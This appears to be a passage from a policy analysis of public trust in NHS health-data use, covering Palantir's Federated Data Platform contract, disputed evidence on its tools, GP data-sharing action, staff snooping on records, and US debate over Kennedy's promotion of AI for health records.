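Confusion also makes surveys of opted-out people hard to interpret. Understanding Patient Data reports that 64 per cent of people who said they had opted out are confident in the NHS's protections, compared with 52 per cent of all respondents, and concludes that opting out reflects caution more than opposition. That may be right, but if the English opt-out rate is a fair guide to the UK, only about one in five of these people had really opted out, so the conclusion mostly describes people whose data the NHS still uses. The survey also found that women were less likely than men to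 report an opt-out, whereas official figures show that women are more likely to opt out.

### What Palantir does for the NHS

Since 2023, the argument over NHS data has centred on the Federated Data Platform and its main supplier, Palantir. Hospitals store information about operating theatres, beds, waiting lists and patients in separate systems. The platform sits on top of these systems and gives staff one view of them, according to the House of Commons Library briefing *What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?* (Powell, 2026). Each hospital trust has its own version and controls the data in it. NHS England runs a national version, and local bodies remove names and NHS numbers from the data they send to it.

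Palantir, supported by Accenture, PwC and others, provides the underlying software, Foundry, which N3C also uses. The contract is worth up to £330 million over seven years and began in March 2024 with a three-year commitment. Under a break clause, NHS England could end it in early 2027 by not extending it.

Ministers have stressed that the company does not own the data. The health minister Zubir Ahmed said, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *NHS* (2026), that the data stay under NHS control at all times. This is legally accurate, but it doesn't establish who can see the records, and NHS England gave wrong information about that.

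Before a programme like this starts, the organisation in charge writes a data protection impact assessment, which lists who will have access. In the version sent to Nicola Byrne, the National Data Guardian and an independent adviser on the use of patient data, only NHS staff with a legitimate need would see identifiable information. In June 2026, Byrne said she had since learned that some contractors' staff could see it too, in the part of the system that prepares national data. According to Digital Health's *Health minister apologises for NHSE error on FDP data access* (2026), Preet Kaur Gill, who had taken over as minister, said she was "very sorry" but called it a documentation error that had not weakened the controls on access.

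*NHS England admits it hid Palantir's access to patient data* (Stan, 2026) reports that the contractors included Palantir's staff. "Hid" implies an intention that nobody has shown. But a serious error in the assessment matters even if it was unintentional, because patients and the Guardian rely on the assessment to judge a system they can't inspect. Engineers may well need to see real records to fix faults, but the NHS could have said so at the start.

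### Does the platform help patients?

The most detailed dispute is about Optica, a tool on the platform that helps staff arrange patients' discharge from hospital. The Health Foundation, an independent charity, found "no noticeable improvement" in discharges associated with it. In *NHS data counters claims that £330m Palantir deal has led to*, Koopman (2026) describes NHS England's unpublished reply. According to the reply, days lost to delayed discharge among long-stay patients fell by 14 to 15 per cent at trusts with Optica and rose by about 3 per cent at the others. They fell by 28 per cent for patients whom staff managed directly through the tool.

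NHS England argues that the Health Foundation included many short stays, which Optica isn't mainly meant to shorten. This is a reasonable point. A gap of about 17 percentage points between the two groups of trusts would also be a large benefit if Optica caused it, but the trusts that adopted it may have been better managed or already working on delays. The 28 per cent figure is even weaker evidence, because staff may have used the tool for patients who were easier to discharge. NHS England also chose its group of patients after seeing an unfavourable result, so it should publish the analysis and let others test different choices.

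Campaigners' figures have problems too. Foxglove, a legal campaign group, found that a third of trusts using the platform's tools were doing fewer operations than before they adopted them. Without a comparison with similar trusts, this doesn't show that the tools caused the fall. For the same reason, a rise at the other two thirds wouldn't show that the tools helped.

The number of users is disputed. Gill told MPs in June that 139 trusts were live on the platform and 170 had signed up (Lowden, 2026, *Doctors not using Palantir platform despite signing up, says HSCC chair*). Layla Moran, who chairs the Health and Social Care Committee, replied that trusts could sign up while their doctors avoided using it. In November, Stanciuc relayed a Guardian report that 29 trusts on an official list of beneficiaries said they didn't use it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Palantir NHS data platform unused at 29 trusts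 listed as benefiting*).

Imperial College London is leading an independent evaluation, but its final report is not due until 2029. The NHS could have had better evidence sooner by introducing each tool at trusts in random order and comparing the trusts that had it with those still waiting for it. It could still do this for new tools.

### Objections to the contractor

Many objections would remain even if the platform worked well. In an open letter, Foxglove's *New health secretary Yvette Cooper* (2026) cites Palantir's work for US defence and intelligence agencies, its support for the Israeli military during the war in Gaza and its chief executive's backing for the Trump administration's immigration crackdown. The last of these is directly connected with health records, because Palantir's software reportedly used Medicaid data to find people ICE might arrest. There is no evidence that NHS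 data have been used in this way. Campaigners argue that patients shouldn't have to depend on a company whose other work they find abhorrent.

McDonald (2026) reports in *Minister insists ownership of patient data not being transferred to Palantir* that Gill answered that the NHS can't choose suppliers according to political preference. Public bodies need rules that treat bidders equally. But distrust of a supplier can also cause practical problems if it makes patients withhold data or doctors avoid the software, and a buyer can reasonably take that into account. In October 2026, the National Data Guardian advised giving trust "substantial weight" in choosing suppliers of such systems (*NDG advises minister on public and professional trust in the FDP*, 2026). She supports the platform's aims and did not recommend keeping or ending the contract.

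Another objection is lock-in, which arises when an organisation has built so much on one company's software that leaving becomes too expensive. This would be a problem with any supplier, however popular. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (2026) names Palantir, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business among the suppliers the public sector depends on, and says the government seems "worryingly comfortable" with this.

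### How much has the row changed behaviour?

Much of the negative news coverage of health data has been about Palantir. Understanding Patient Data's *Health data in the headlines* (2026) analysed 1,329 articles about patient data, 43 per cent of them negative. Of the 243 about Palantir, 84 per cent were negative, and these made up more than a third of all the negative coverage.

In the May survey, a third of people remembered stories about Palantir. Of these, 41 per cent (about 14 per cent of all adults) said the stories had made them more likely to opt out or stay opted out, and 29 per cent said they had not. Far fewer acted. James Frith, who succeeded Gill, told MPs in August that opt-outs had risen by about 60,000 in four months, roughly 0.1 per cent of England's population (Stanciuc, 2026, *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients to opt*). In June 2021, about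 60,000 people opted out every day and a half.

Frith played down the rise by comparing it with 2021, when he said the rate had climbed from below 1 per cent to above 5 per cent, although it had started at 2.77 per cent. He also blamed media interest rather than anything the programme had done, but some of that interest concerned contractors' access, which NHS England had failed to disclose. He was more open than most ministers about the danger, and warned that the NHS might not achieve its ten-year plan if patients stopped sharing their data.

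Registering a National Data Opt-out is also a poor way to protest against Palantir. Mathieson (2026) reports in *NHS patients can't opt out of Palantir's data platform* that Gill told Parliament the opt-out doesn't currently apply to the platform's products, in most cases because they support patients' own care. Someone who opts out because of Palantir therefore leaves their data in its platform but withdraws it from some medical research that may have nothing to do with the company.

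By the end of September, 44,000 patients had filed formal objections under data protection law (Stanciuc, 2026, *Palantir NHS data platform*). NHS England said it would respond. A campaign organised these objections, so their number shows how well it mobilised people who already cared and doesn't measure public opinion.

### The contract decision

Two parliamentary committees urged the government to use the break clause. In a letter, the Health and Social Care Committee said that "serious mistrust" could deter patients from sharing information, according to Health Tech World's *MPs urge health minister to drop Palantir data platform* (2026). The committee also noted that NHS England had acknowledged a lack of evidence for the claimed benefits, as Healthcare Management's *Government urged to drop Palantir's Federated Data Platform* reports.

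On 16 November 2026, Frith announced that Palantir's NHS contract would continue until 2029 and then end. Stan (2026), in *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now*, reports that the search for a new supplier will begin in the second half of 2027 and take about 18 months. The new contract is meant to favour open standards, which would make it easier to change supplier again. Frith called the extension "a bridge, not the destination", but did not say whether Palantir could bid.

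Palantir welcomed the decision as good news for patients. Foxglove called it a possible step forward but argued that the extension looked like the lock-in it had warned about (Hegarty (2026), in *Government announces FDP contract to end in 2029*). There is a practical case for the two-year extension, because hospitals that use the software to schedule operations can't replace it immediately. But on this timetable the NHS may have to choose the next supplier before the final independent evaluation of the current platform is available.

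### GPs, the Single Patient Record and staff snooping

The BMJ's *GPs to withhold “non-essential” patient data as part of collective action* (2026) reported that, from 1 May 2026, the BMA urged GP practices in England to review their agreements to share patient data with other organisations. The action grew out of a dispute over a national contract that 99 per cent of the union's GP members had rejected, so it is a poor measure of what GPs think about data sharing. The union chose to act on data sharing partly because it expected patient groups to approve, and it mentioned both Palantir and the UK Biobank breach.

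The same month, the union responded to reports that a new law would order GPs and hospitals to share data for the Single Patient Record. The government wants this record to combine each patient's information from across the NHS, so that a hospital doctor could see what a GP had prescribed. Katie Bramall, who chairs the union's GP committee, said hospital staff could already view live GP records, and asked why the NHS needed another system. She also wanted patients to be able to see in the NHS App who had opened their records and why.

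The public seems to support the idea more than the union does. In the May survey, 40 per cent of people remembered news about the law. Of these, 51 per cent said it had made them more supportive of the use of patient data, and 17 per cent said it had not. This may be because the benefit is easy to understand, as most patients have had to repeat their history to a new doctor. The figures need caution, though, because 43 per cent of those who remembered stories about UK Biobank also said the stories had made them more supportive, only weeks after its data had appeared for sale. Some may have been thinking of UK Biobank's research, or may have tended to agree with the question.

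Bramall's demand addresses a real risk. In November 2026, the ICO's *UK health sector warned to tackle medical record snooping* (2026) cited more than 300 reports of unauthorised access from health organisations since January. Staff had looked up people they knew or records they had no reason to open. The ICO wrote to over 200 health leaders and asked each for a personal assurance that their safeguards worked.

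These figures include only cases that an organisation noticed and reported. The ICO has prosecuted 16 health workers in ten years, so staff who snoop are unlikely to end up in court. Removing names from research data doesn't prevent snooping, because staff do it in the identifiable records used for treatment. A single record that more staff can open would give more of them the opportunity to snoop. If patients could see the access log, they could check it for names that shouldn't be there, such as that of a former partner who works at the hospital.

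### Kennedy's AI plans

In the United States, autism groups opposed a federal registry in 2025, and unions objected to the collection of federal workers' claims. Other critics, including some from Kennedy's own "Make America Healthy Again" (MAHA) movement, have criticised his promotion of AI.

At a MAHA summit around the end of September 2026, Kennedy said AI would free Americans from "medical tyranny" by letting them check their doctors' advice. *MAHA Goes Digital* (Kyrylenko, 2026), an article in the conservative magazine *The New American*, reports that he also advocated using AI to store, link and access their health data, and calls the result an "algorithmic medical state". Many of Kennedy's followers distrust both large companies and the government, so a plan that gives both a role in handling medical records was bound to worry some of them.

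ABC News' *RFK Jr.'s embrace of AI confounds some MAHA allies and medical experts* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic sponsored a MAHA summit, along with more than a dozen other companies with business before the government. Sponsors paid up to $300,000, and many got speaking slots on panels with senior health officials. Robert Malone, a critic of mRNA vaccines who had served on a federal vaccine panel under Kennedy, called this "classic pay-to-play" and complained that the movement's doctors, patients and activists had no representation. Tony Lyons, who runs the group that organised the summit, replied that he was trying to build the biggest movement possible to get things done.

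Ezekiel Emanuel, a cancer specialist and bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, objected that chatbots learn from the medical literature, so a good one will mostly repeat the experts whom Kennedy wants people to question. Emily Hilliard, an HHS spokesperson, said this was only one narrow use of the technology. She said Kennedy wants people to understand their own data and make better decisions with their doctors.

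A patient who asks a chatbot to explain a blood test is using her record for her own care, which doesn't require a national database or a theory about vaccines. But the privacy risk grows when she gives her records to an app, because HIPAA usually doesn't cover the app. CBS News' *AI, tech leaders are lobbying Trump health officials*, an investigation by KFF Health News, describes a year-long campaign by officials, financiers and technology companies to persuade Americans to manage their records this way. The companies also used a government-run chat room to press for light regulation and for the government to pay for AI health apps as it pays doctors. Officials who want patients' trust would do better to settle the rules for these apps before promoting them.

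### What has raised acceptance?

There is little evidence that changing a programme has raised acceptance, partly because governments have seldom tested such changes. When the NHS replaced an older opt-out with the present one in 2018, it wrote to people who had already objected. According to medConfidential, the letters encouraged them to opt back in, but the monthly opt-out totals kept rising. Postponing the 2021 data collection stopped the surge in objections but did not reverse it.

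Deliberation has the best results, but the juries changed the minds of only a few dozen people, who had days to think. Their verdicts are more useful for choosing a design than for predicting how the public will react to it. The support for OpenSAFELY suggests that people value controls they can check. However, the jurors compared whole schemes, so their votes don't show how much the public logs mattered on their own.

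In the May survey, people who remembered news about the Single Patient Record, which promises better care, were the most likely to say it had made them more supportive of data use. But the promise of better care may not be the reason, because stories about UK Biobank drew a similar response: 43 per cent said they had become more supportive and 24 per cent said they had not. Frith's decision on Palantir will eventually provide another test, because the NHS can compare opt-outs and doctors' use of the platform before and after 2029. Before then, the NHS could introduce Bramall's access log in some regions first and measure whether patients there became more willing to share their data than patients elsewhere.
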